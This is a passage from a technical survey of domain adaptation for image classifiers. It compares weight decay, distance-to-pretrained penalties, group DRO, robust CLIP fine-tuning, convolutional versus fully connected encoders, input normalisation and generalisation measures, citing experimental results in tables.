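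On three Office-31 transfers, this approach averaged 90.8%, against 89.5% for gradient reversal with a single shared encoder. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the approach also uses separate encoders, which add freedom that the penalty partly removes. Rozantsev and colleagues isolated the penalty only in a drone detection task, with many synthetic images and 200 labelled real images of drones from the target domain. Adding the penalty to the full method, which also used the target labels, raised average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.711 to 0.732. In a simpler version, they fine-tuned a network on the real images, and penalising its distance from the network trained on synthetic images raised average precision from 0.612 to 0.655.

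Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) studied feature norms rather than weight norms in *Larger Norm More Transferable*. They found that target features had much smaller norms than source features, and that raising both to a large common range substantially improved adaptation. If anything, this is evidence against limits that work by shrinking the encoder's output.

### Strong weight decay and the worst-served group

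The best-known result in favour of strong weight decay under distribution shift comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, where some groups (combinations of label and background in Waterbirds, and of label and gender in CelebA) are rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show a waterbird on land. They measured test accuracy on the group where the model was least accurate.

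The experiments compared two objectives. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest loss among the groups, which requires knowing the group of every training example. The standard weight decay coefficient was 0.0001, and the strong one was 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The accuracies are percentages.

| Data | Objective | Standard decay | Strong decay | Early stopping |
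|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | average loss | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | average loss | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

With standard decay, every model fit the training images almost perfectly, so both losses were close to zero and the choice of objective made little difference on CelebA. Strong decay prevented a perfect fit, so the model misclassified some training images. When it was trained to minimise the average loss, these errors fell mostly on the rare group, and training accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. Under group DRO it was 97.5%, and overall test accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point.

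Stopping training early produced the same pattern without changing the penalty. This suggests that the gain comes from not fully fitting the training data, and that keeping weights small is just one way to prevent a full fit. Stronger decay didn't help a BERT model judge whether two sentences agree, but early stopping raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%.

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) confirmed that the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group widens as regularisation weakens, for every regulariser it tried. Test accuracy on that group fluctuated widely during training, so the exact figures depend on when training stops.

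In unsupervised adaptation, the target examples have no labels, so group DRO can't compute a target loss. The average-loss results in the table apply best to this setting, and there strong decay lowered worst-group accuracy by 39 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. Ordinary training still did much worse than group DRO when Sagawa and colleagues chose the decay and the number of epochs by worst-group validation accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO.

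### Staying close to pretrained weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine compared weight decay with the distance penalty. They fine-tuned a ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet or on Places 365 (a collection of scene photographs), on labelled images of new classes. They then put the original output layer back and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on the original task. The figures in the table are percentages, except in the last two columns, which show losses in percentage points.

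| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, distance penalty | Original task lost, weight decay | Original task lost, distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

The penalties have the same form but differ in their reference point, so comparing them separates the effect of a small norm from that of a small distance to a good starting point. Keeping the distance small works better on every task, by 1.1 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 or less over five runs. The experiment isn't domain adaptation, since the new images have labels and the classes change. For adaptation, the loss on the original task is perhaps more informative than the accuracy on the new one, because it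 shows how well the network still performs on images that fine-tuning never used.

Gouk and colleagues then compared a penalty with a hard limit by fine-tuning a ResNet-101 on seven labelled datasets, with five runs each. The last column gives the average over the seven datasets.

| Limit on the distance | Aircraft | Caltech objects | Mean of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 51.8 | 75.3 | 71.4 |
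| Frobenius penalty | 60.2 | 79.9 | 77.1 |
| Frobenius projection | 69.6 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| row-sum penalty | 58.5 | 79.2 | 73.7 |
| row-sum projection | 72.0 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Projection beat the corresponding penalty on average, though not on the Caltech objects. Under projection, many layers ended exactly at their radius, so the limit was active. Gouk and colleagues also varied the radii on a dataset of pet breeds. Very small radii caused underfitting, the tuned radii worked best, and much larger ones caused slight overfitting. This is the clearest direct evidence that limiting weights controls capacity in a deep network, but the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

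### Fine-tuning large models without losing accuracy on shifted data

Research on robust fine-tuning tests models on shifted data. It usually starts from CLIP, which is pretrained on pairs of images and captions and can classify images without further training by comparing them with class names. Fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset improves accuracy on that dataset but can reduce it on images in other styles. Unlike unsupervised adaptation, robust fine-tuning uses no target images during training.

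*Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (Tian, Dai and colleagues, 2023) sets a separate limit for each layer. The radius of each layer's projection is learned during training, because choosing dozens of radii by hand is impractical.

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, use a simpler rule, which they call selective projection decay. At each step, it compares a layer's displacement from its pretrained weights with the direction in which the loss currently falls. If the two point broadly the same way, the layer moves freely. If they point in opposite directions, so that

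$$-\nabla J(w)\cdot(w - w^0) < 0,$$

the program pulls the layer back towards $w^0$. With the default strength of 1, it cancels any increase in distance. A layer that has moved from 0.40 to 0.42 goes back to 0.40, and with a strength of 2 it would go to 0.38.

They fine-tuned CLIP on the clipart images of DomainNet with penalties of many strengths, then tested it on photographs, sketches, paintings and quick drawings. Without a penalty, the weights ended 0.59 from their starting point and accuracy on the other styles was 41.3%. A uniform penalty that cut the distance to 0.34 left this accuracy at 41.1%. The selective rule reached 45.3% at the same distance. Stronger uniform penalties mostly lowered accuracy, and the strongest reduced accuracy on clipart itself from 79.9% to 27.3%.

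Keeping the weights close to their starting values isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy on other styles. Within the selective runs, Tian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between distance from the starting weights and accuracy on the other styles, but a network trained with the uniform penalty can end up at the same distance with no gain. Which layers move, and when, seems to matter more than the total distance. Across all 30 pairs of training and test styles, accuracy on the test style averaged 30.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 30.6% with the uniform penalty and 37.3% with the selective rule.

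The same study fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on four shifted versions of the dataset: newly collected photographs, photographs chosen to be hard to classify, artistic renditions and sketches.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| uniform distance penalty | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| selective rule | 84.2 | 50.1 |
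| ordinary fine-tuning, then averaging with CLIP | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| selective rule, then averaging with CLIP | 81.7 | 56.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 16 points on ImageNet and lost 2.6 on the shifted versions. WiSE-FT gave the largest improvement. It fine-tunes the network, then takes a weighted average of the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, so it too reduces the distance from the pretrained weights. It loses about 3 points on ImageNet and requires a pretrained model that can already do the task.

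A uniform penalty sometimes helps under shift. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller transformer to label the pixels of clean photographs, then tested it on foggy, blurred, noisy and brightened ones. The overlap score on the altered images was 44.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, 43.6 with a row-sum penalty, 56.7 with a uniform distance penalty, 57.0 with a learned radius for each layer and 60.1 with the selective rule.

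These results support keeping weights near a good starting point while letting some layers move more than others, but they don't support small weights as such. The advantage also depends on the starting point. Tian and colleagues note that CLIP models fine-tuned on other styles do badly on quick drawings, probably because CLIP saw few of them in pretraining. A network trained from scratch on MNIST has no comparable knowledge of photographic backgrounds, so the gains on CLIP are weak evidence about small digit encoders.

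Some fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA, add small new matrices to frozen pretrained weights. The product of these matrices starts at zero, so weight decay on them pulls the model towards its pretrained state, and limiting their norm is largely the same as limiting the model's distance from that state. With LoRA on a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters, replacing uniform decay with the selective rule changed accuracy on nine shifted sets of questions about images by between −0.5 and +1.8 points, much less than the gain on DomainNet.

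In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) limit how far the fine-tuned model's function, rather than its weights, moves from the pretrained model's on simulated shifted images. They add a smoothness penalty with the same aim as virtual adversarial training. Across several CLIP models, they report better accuracy than earlier penalties on both the fine-tuning data and shifted data. Measuring the distance between functions also avoids the problem with normalisation layers, because two sets of weights that compute the same function are at distance zero.

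## Experiments that compare architectures

A practitioner can tighten or loosen a depth limit, a norm limit or a Lipschitz cap. An architecture instead rules out certain functions altogether, however small their weights. The standard example is convolution, which Chuang and colleagues recommended in 2019 as one way to limit an encoder.

### What a convolutional layer restricts

The first layer of the digit encoder that Chuang and colleagues used applies 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels to a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels. It turns the image's 2,352 numbers into 64 maps of 24 by 24 features, or 36,864 numbers. A fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would have a separate weight for each pair of input and output, or 86.7 million weights.

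Convolution removes most of them in two steps. Local connections let each output depend only on a window of 5 by 5 pixels in three colours, or 75 inputs, which leaves 2.76 million weights. Weight sharing then makes each filter use the same 75 weights at all 576 positions, which leaves 4,800. Locality alone cuts the number by a factor of 31, and sharing cuts it by a further factor of 576. (These counts leave out the bias terms.)

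The features also keep the spatial layout of the input, so a feature in the top left of a map comes from pixels in the top left of the image. A fully connected layer can instead send information from any pixel to any output.

Depth weakens the local restriction. After the two original convolutions and their pooling layers, each feature depends on a window of 16 by 16 pixels. Adding one 3-by-3 convolution widens the window to 24 pixels, and after three, every feature can depend on the whole image. The encoders in the depth sweep on MNIST to MNIST-M had up to six added convolutions, so the restriction was much weaker in the deeper ones. That may be partly why they did worse, but the sweep can't separate this effect from the other effects of depth.

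### How many labelled examples each architecture needs

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional network can, by setting most of its weights to zero and sharing the rest across positions. Any advantage of convolution must therefore depend on which function training finds. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) use a symmetry argument to prove that such an advantage exists.

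Rotating every training and test image by the same orthogonal matrix scrambles the pixels but preserves all distances. A fully connected network with random Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent, learns the scrambled task exactly as well as the original. This is because rotating the first layer's weights along with the images leaves all outputs and gradients the same, and the rotated starting weights are just as likely as the original ones. So the network can't benefit from the way pixels are arranged in an image.

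In the simplest example, an image has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the sign of that pixel. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half of the test images use a pixel that no training image used. The inner products of these test images with the training images are all zero. By the symmetry, the prediction can depend only on those inner products, so the network does no better than chance on these images, and its overall error is at least 25%. With 784 pixels, this holds for any training set of up to 391 examples. A convolution with a single shared weight, followed by a sum over all positions, can learn the task from one example.

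The main theorem uses a task in which the label indicates which half of the pixels has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network of any depth or width needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn this task, while the number of examples a two-layer convolutional network needs does not depend on $d$.

The theorem covers gradient descent, with or without momentum or weight decay. The Adam optimiser adjusts each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry under rotations but keeps it under shuffles of the pixels. For Adam, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap between fully connected and convolutional networks, on a texture task where the network must tell whether two white pixels are adjacent or separated. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an expected error of 25%, which is 79 examples for $d = 784$ pixels. A convolutional network has a 99%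 probability of learning the task perfectly from nine examples. Chuang and colleagues trained with Adam, so only the weaker result applies to their networks.

Neither result separates locality from weight sharing. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) does, using a task closer to vision. An image consists of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern $w^*$ multiplied by the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and everything else is noise. The paper compares three networks, each of which sums the outputs of a single hidden layer of $k$ units. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise level, and its last column is for a 28-by-28 image cut into 49 patches of 16 pixels.

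| Network | Weights | Labelled examples needed | With $k=49$, $d=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | $k^2d$ | at least $k^2d$ | 38,416 |
| locally connected, separate weights | $kd$ | at least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ | 784 to 3,185 |
| convolutional, shared weights | $d$ | at most $k+d$ | 65 |

The fully connected network needs $k$ times as many samples because it has to learn where the patches are, and another factor of $k$ because it learns the pattern separately for each patch. Local connections remove the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second.

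These theorems all assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so they do not cover domain adaptation. They also concern a shortage of labels, whereas MNIST has 60,000 labelled images, enough for a fully connected network to classify new MNIST digits well.

### A shift that weight sharing can undo

A slightly changed version of the patch task shows how an architecture can help under a shift. Suppose there are ten patches and little noise. The pattern always appears in one of the first five patches in the source domain and in one of the last five in the target domain. The two labels are equally common in both domains, and the predictor checks whether the network's summed output is positive.

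A convolutional network applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results, so swapping patches does not change its output. Each such network therefore has the same error on the source and target domains. The latent divergence is 0, and the embedding complexity term is also 0 because any two convolutional encoders disagree equally often on source and target inputs.

A locally connected network has separate weights for the last five patches, and the source labels don't determine them. Domain-invariant training can set each patch's weights to $w^*$ or $-w^*$, and because the labels are balanced, both choices match the source features equally well. The 32 resulting encoders are equally good under the training objective, and their average target error is one half. The encoder with $w^*$ in every patch has a target error of 0, and the one with $-w^*$ in all five has a target error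 of 100%. These two agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the embedding complexity term is 1.

Here weight sharing removes the freedom that causes the problem, but it does not help with a different shift. If the pattern stays in the same patches and the target domain reverses its sign, every convolutional network that is right on the source is wrong on the target. The features still match perfectly, so the error does not show up in the training objective. Whether an architecture helps depends on whether it ignores what changes between the domains.

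### A fully connected encoder on MNIST to MNIST-M

From MNIST to MNIST-M, the background changes but the digits stay in place, so weight sharing does not remove the shift by construction. Chuang and colleagues replaced DANN's convolutional encoder with a fully connected one on this pair. Target error was much higher than with convolutions, and it grew as they added layers. It was even higher than with source-only training, so adaptation made the results worse.

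Both encoders seem to have aligned the domains. In the 2020 paper, Chuang and colleagues projected the features of both encoders to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. With the fully connected encoder, the source and target features overlapped but the classes did not match up, whereas with the convolutional encoder both the domains and the classes were well aligned. This evidence is only qualitative, because t-SNE can distort distances, but the fully connected encoder's result is what one would expect from swapped classes and not from a domain classifier that failed to train.

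The symmetry argument may explain this. Only the first layer of DANN's encoder takes pixels as input, so the argument extends to the whole training procedure, including the domain classifier. If the pixels of all MNIST and MNIST-M images were shuffled in the same way, a fully connected DANN trained with Adam would do just as well on average as on the original images. It therefore can't use the continuity of strokes or the tendency of neighbouring pixels in a photograph to be similar. A person matching shuffled digits on shuffled photographs to shuffled digits on black would find many matchings about equally plausible.

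The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of restricting the encoder. It covers one pair of domains, and it changes locality, weight sharing and pooling together. The 2020 paper lists layer sizes only for the convolutional encoder, so readers can't compare the two networks by their number of weights. The comparison with source-only training would be more informative if that model also had a fully connected encoder, because then the alignment alone would have caused the harm, but the paper doesn't specify which encoder it had.

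Convolution does not guarantee successful adaptation either. A 16 by 16 pixel window is enough to detect a photographic background, so the embedding complexity term is probably close to 1 for both kinds of encoder on this pair, and the theorem does not explain the difference between them. The deep convolutional encoders in the depth sweep lost accuracy, and on SVHN to MNIST the convolutional DANN of Shu and colleagues did worse than a source-only model. Convolution seems more likely to help training find the correct alignment than to make the wrong ones impossible.

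### Removing brightness and contrast from the input

A model can also become invariant to a change through a fixed operation on its input. Shu and colleagues did this with instance normalisation, which takes each colour channel of each image, subtracts the mean pixel value $\mu(x)$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \ell(\gamma x+\beta) = \ell(x) \quad\text{for every } \gamma > 0 \text{ and every } \beta.$$

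The second equation is the invariance, so brightening an image or increasing its contrast does not change what the network receives. Shu and colleagues wanted to narrow the class of models without excluding the classifier that works best on the two domains together. The invariance fits this aim because overall brightness and contrast rarely determine what an image shows.

On MNIST-M, this invariance can remove the domain shift for some images but not others. If ink covers a fifth of an MNIST image, with ink at 1 and background at 0, normalisation maps the ink to 2 and the background to −0.5. On a uniform grey photograph of brightness 0.3, the ink becomes 0.7 and the background 0.3, and normalisation again gives 2 and −0.5, so the source and target images become identical. On a photograph of brightness 0.7, the ink is darker than its surroundings, and normalisation gives −2 and 0.5, the negative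 of the normalised MNIST image. The invariance requires $\gamma > 0$, so it does not cover inverted images.

If normalisation makes a source image and a target image identical, any encoder must give them the same features. This weakens the construction in which an unrestricted encoder swaps the classes, because that construction needs domains that do not overlap. But normalisation does not remove the texture in real MNIST-M backgrounds.

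The table gives target accuracy in percent with the original and the normalised images. VADA is DANN with the entropy and smoothness penalties.

| Source to target | Source-only, original | Source-only, normalised | VADA, original | VADA, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 58.5 | 59.9 | 97.7 | 95.7 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 77.0 | 82.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 27.9 | 40.9 | 47.5 | 73.3 |
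| synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.9 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.6 | 86.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 63.6 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 71.4 |

The source-only model improved on six of the seven tasks, and its average gain over all seven was 4.0 points. VADA gained 25.8 points on MNIST to SVHN, changed by less than half a point on two tasks, and lost 1.7 to 3.4 points on the other four.

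The gain of 25.8 points does not isolate the effect of normalisation, because Shu and colleagues used the entropy penalty in the first stage of training only on the normalised images. On the original images of that task, it quickly led to a degenerate solution. Two safer comparisons make a gain of at least 13 points plausible. The source-only model rose by 13.0 points with normalisation, and plain DANN on normalised images, without either penalty, reached 60.6%, which is 13.1 points above VADA on the original images. Some of the rest may come from the entropy penalty.

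It is harder to explain why normalisation lowers accuracy on some tasks. VADA trains on the target images, so it can probably learn to ignore brightness and contrast without normalisation when the task is not too hard. Normalisation then adds little and discards some information, which could matter for everyday photographs such as those in CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The second training stage, DIRT-T, closed the gap on SVHN to MNIST, where both versions reached 99.4%. On MNIST to SVHN, normalisation still helped, with 76.5% accuracy against 54.5% without it. The mixup penalty of Mao and colleagues did well on this task without normalisation, though its accuracy varied widely between runs, so a better training method can replace much of the built-in invariance, but less reliably.

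Normalisation narrows the class of models in the same way on every task, but its effect on VADA ranged from −3.4 to +25.8 points. The benefit seems to depend on whether the domains differ mainly in brightness and contrast, and on whether the model would have learned to handle those differences without normalisation.

### Newer backbones and what pretraining adds

Most adaptation methods for photographs start from a backbone, a large pretrained network that serves as all or most of the encoder. For years this was usually a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied the architecture, size, pretraining loss and pretraining dataset in *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*. They found that simply using a state-of-the-art backbone beat the best existing adaptation methods by 10.7% on Office-Home, which contains household and office objects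 in four styles, and by 5.5% on DomainNet.

This result is strong practical evidence, but a state-of-the-art backbone usually differs from a ResNet in architecture, size and pretraining data at once. Published methods are also hard to compare because researchers train them in different software with different settings. *UDA-Bench* (2024) addresses this by running several adaptation methods in one framework under the same conditions, while varying the backbone and its pretraining.

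*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (October 2026) helps to separate the effects of architecture and pretraining because it trains a ResNet and a vision transformer, ViT-B, each from scratch and from pretrained weights. Like a convolutional network, a vision transformer shares weights across image patches, but it lacks local connections because each layer lets every patch draw on every other. The table shows target accuracy in percent, averaged over the six transfers reported for each dataset. The ViT-B column appears to show a model trained on source labels alone.

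| Data | Starting weights | ResNet, source-only | ResNet, DANN | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | random | 15.3 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| Office-31 | pretrained | 72.0 | 73.5 | 91.9 |
| Office-Home | random | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Office-Home | pretrained | 53.8 | 53.6 | 80.6 |
| DomainNet | pretrained | 32.1 | 42.5 | 44.2 |

When trained from random weights, the transformer beat the source-only ResNet by 6.1 points on Office-31 and lost to it by 1.6 points on Office-Home. With pretrained weights, it led by 19.9 and 26.8 points, so most of its advantage on these datasets appeared only with pretraining. The comparison from scratch is weak evidence about architecture, however, because these datasets are far too small to train either network. An accuracy of 8% to 10% on the 65 classes of Office-Home is not far above guessing, so any advantage of a better architecture would be hard to detect.

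This design does not separate the effect of architecture from that of size. ViT-B has about 86 million weights, while a ResNet-50, the usual choice on these benchmarks, has about 26 million. The pretraining data may differ too, since developers have often pretrained vision transformers on collections larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet. The lead of 20 to 27 points can therefore be attributed only to the combination of architecture, size and pretraining.

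On the two smaller datasets, the choice of backbone mattered far more than adaptation. DANN raised the pretrained ResNet's score by 1.5 points on Office-31 and lowered it by 0.2 on Office-Home. On DomainNet, which has nearly 600,000 images, DANN raised the score by 10.4 points, nearly to the transformer's level. When the ResNet started from random weights, DANN's gain of 13.8 points on Office-31 came mostly from the two transfers between webcam and DSLR pictures, which look very similar. The average gain on the four transfers that involve Amazon's product pictures was 3.0 points.

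These results fit poorly with the view that an encoder adapts well because its class of functions is small. A ViT-B can represent the same functions whether its starting weights are random or pretrained, so the embedding complexity term is the same in both cases. Yet pretraining raised accuracy on the transfer from Amazon to webcam pictures from 14.8% to 95.0%, because the starting weights led training to a different function in the same class.

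Part of that gain comes from extra information rather than a preference for suitable functions. Pretraining on ImageNet adds more than a million labelled photographs, many showing objects like those in Office-31, so the pretrained model has in effect been trained on a much wider source domain. Harun and colleagues' findings on frozen networks are consistent with this, as the number of classes in the training data mattered more than the architecture.

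Training a pretrained transformer further to align the domains can also lower its accuracy. Jiao and colleagues' method first trains the encoder without class labels, on a contrastive loss and a domain-adversarial loss, then freezes it and fits a predictor to the source labels. When applied to the pretrained ViT-B, the method scored below the plain ViT-B on all 18 single-source transfers, averaging 88.6% on Office-31, 74.7% on Office-Home and 37.1% on DomainNet. The first stage lasts 800 epochs, which is probably long enough to overwrite much of what the encoder learned in pretraining. As a next step, Jiao and colleagues suggest finding a better way to combine their objective with supervised pretraining. They did not run DANN on the transformer or limit how far its weights could move, so their results do not show whether a limit on the encoder would have prevented the drop in accuracy.

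## Comparisons across many networks, and choosing a limit without target labels

Most of the experiments so far change one limit in a few networks. Another kind of study trains thousands of networks with varied settings, computes complexity measures for each, and checks whether ranking the networks by these measures matches ranking them by error. If small norms or Lipschitz constants go with good results on shifted data, these studies should show it.

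### Complexity measures without a shift

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, so the networks fitted the training data about equally well. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total above 10,000. None of the experiments involved domain shift.

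They compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap (test error minus training error) and scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and the score is the average over all pairs. A measure that justifies a limit on complexity should score well above 0.

| Measure | All networks | Networks that differ only in depth |
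|---|---|---|
| number of weights | −0.175 | −0.909 |
| bound from the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.908 |
| distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 0.526 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.330 |
| path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 |
| sharpness | 0.484 | 0.824 |

The spectral bound, similar to that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, put about three in four pairs of networks in the wrong order. Deeper networks had smaller gaps, but the bound grew with depth. Distance from the starting weights also ranked the networks backwards overall, although it did better among networks that differed only in depth.

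Sharpness measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error. The path norm is the square root of the network's summed outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. The small network used earlier has a first layer with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ and a second layer $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$. With the weights squared, the hidden units receive 9 and 41 and the output is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 41 = 12.2$, so the path norm is 3.49. That lies between the network's exact Lipschitz constant, 2.85, and the product of its spectral norms, 6.71. Shifting a factor from the encoder to the predictor leaves the path norm unchanged, so limiting the path norm avoids the loophole that weakens a cap on the encoder alone.

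A good score does not prove that a measure explains anything. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also computed the correlation while changing one setting at a time, then averaged the results over the seven settings. On this average, the depth-only measure falls to 0.11, but the path norm falls only to 0.311. Even then, a change such as a higher learning rate could lower both the measure and the gap without one causing the other.

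Later work has been more critical of these measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of them in 1.6 million ranking comparisons and found that every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental condition. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can alter them greatly while barely affecting the network.

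### The same test on shifted domains

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, ran a similar study under domain shift. They trained about 12,000 networks on RotatedMNIST, VLCS and PACS, which each contain several domains. In RotatedMNIST, the digits are rotated by a different angle in each domain, and VLCS combines several collections of photographs. They trained each network on some of a dataset's domains with ordinary supervised learning, without alignment, and tested it on a new domain. For each choice of training domains, they drew 100 random settings of learning rate and batch size, plus dropout and weight decay on VLCS and PACS.

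The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between each measure and the target error, averaged over datasets and domains. It also runs from −1 to 1, but Vedantam and colleagues flipped the sign of some measures so that every correlation with target error is positive. For the last two columns, they combined the measure with source error in a regression, using either one formula for all domains or a separate formula for each setting.

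| Measure | Alone | With source error, one formula | With source error, separate formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| source validation error | 0.712 | – | – |
| entropy of predictions on target images | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| slope of the model at target images | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| path norm | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| departure from straight-line predictions between target images | 0.279 | 0.515 | 0.749 |
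| how well a classifier can tell the domains apart | 0.151 | 0.360 | 0.753 |
| sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |

Source error alone predicted target error better than any measure of complexity did. The path norm's 0.390 is one of the flipped correlations. *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* reports in its appendix that networks with larger path norms tended to have lower target error, the reverse of what the theory suggests. A likely reason is that every network trained for 5,000 steps, while learning rates differed by up to a factor of 100. The runs with the lowest learning rates probably ended with small weights and high error. This would also explain why adding the path norm to source error doesn't improve the prediction, since source error also reflects poor training.

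The slope measure is the norm of the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs, a local version of the whole model's Lipschitz constant. Combined with source error, it gave the highest correlation in the table, 0.834. This fits the evidence from virtual adversarial training that behaviour near target data matters. But fitting the separate formulas requires target labels, and the slope alone had a correlation of 0.83 on RotatedMNIST and about 0 on PACS and VLCS.

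The Ben-David theory also predicted poorly. The sum of source error and estimated divergence between the domains reached 0.152, and adding the best joint risk, which requires target labels, raised this to 0.509. The bounds were loose because the divergence was large. A classifier could tell source features from target features even in networks that worked well on both domains.

These results don't test a limit on the encoder. Vedantam and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, so they have no evidence about depth or width. They repeated the analysis with 3,000 networks trained on VLCS by Deep CORAL, which matches simple statistics of the features across the training domains, and most measures performed about the same. The effect of a penalty also can't be predicted from correlations among networks trained without a limit. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can make training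 harder, and that ordinary training already regularises a network in ways an experimenter cannot switch off.

### A tighter limit for unseen domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, did change a limit directly. DG stands for domain generalisation, where a learner has labelled data from several domains and none from the test domain. They treat domains as random draws from a distribution over domains. For a loss between 0 and 1, with $n$ training domains and $m$ labelled examples in each, they prove that with probability at least $1-2\delta$

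$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{mn} + 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $R(f)$ is the expected risk on a new domain, $\hat R(f)$ the training error, and $\mathrm{Rad}_k$ the Rademacher complexity of the model class on $k$ examples. Bounds for a single domain lack the two terms that depend on $n$ alone. A model can overfit both the training domains and the training examples, so the best model for a new domain should be simpler than the best model for domains seen in training.

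The bound is vacuous for the usual number of training domains. With three domains and $\delta = 0.05$, its last term alone is 2.35, and that term falls below 1 only with 17 or more domains.

The experiments support the qualitative prediction. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, with a penalty on the squared weights, on features from frozen vision transformers that had been pretrained without labels by a method called DINO. They tried 21 penalty strengths, and in all their benchmarks the best strength for a new domain was greater than the best strength for new images from familiar domains.

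They then chose the strength in two ways, neither of which used the test domain. The first was to pick the strength that did best on held-out images from the training domains. The second was to leave out one whole training domain at a time and pick the strength that did best on it. The table gives accuracies in percent. SVIRO contains images of car interiors, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife pictures taken by cameras at different locations.

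| Data | Larger transformer, held-out images | Larger transformer, held-out domain | Penalty stronger by a factor of about | Smaller transformer, held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 70.6 | 74.3 | 27 | 73.0 |
| VLCS | 80.5 | 80.4 | 1.2 | 80.4 |
| Office-Home | 73.1 | 73.6 | 3.4 | 72.2 |
| SVIRO | 95.3 | 97.2 | 100 | 94.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 38.8 | 45.4 | 250 | 37.1 |

Choosing the penalty by holding out a whole domain gained 2.5 points on average and led to a stronger penalty every time. This is the cleanest evidence that a tighter norm limit helps under shift, because training a linear classifier involves no local optima or stopping rule that could confound the comparison. But the limit applies only to the predictor, because the encoder is frozen. This selection rule also needs several labelled source domains, while the usual unsupervised adaptation task has only one.

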